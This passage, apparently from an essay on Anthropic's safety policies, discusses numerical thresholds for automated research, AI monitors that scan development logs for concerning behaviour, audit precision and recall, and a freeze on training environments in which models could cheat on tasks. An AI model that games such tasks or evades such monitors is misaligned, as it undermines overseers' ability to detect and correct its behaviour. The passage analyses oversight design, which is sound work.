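Anthropic does use numbers to describe its models' capabilities. Its threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. thezvi reports that Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% on an internal test of research skill could replace its research staff, and that its best model scored 62.8%. Anthropic could state a similar figure for monitors just as easily, though verifying it would be more difficult.

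For models that reach the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour. This would be a demanding standard for coverage, but it would not guarantee recall, because a monitor can read every log and still miss half of the real cases.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request such a review but did not for the August report. An outside reviewer with access to the unfiltered flags could draw the random sample that the public figures lack.

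A numerical threshold would protect against false passes only if the developer couldn't change it after seeing the results. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. thezvi accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but wants much stronger justification when they do so in response to a pending event. Lowering a monitor's threshold after a failed audit gives the monitor another chance to pass, just as repeating the audit does, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

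Anthropic's checks on training environments show how a gate can fail even when the automated monitor is right. In April 2026, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as tasks that models could cheat on, and reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a precision audit, the same mistake would make the monitor look less precise than it is, which could keep a gate shut.
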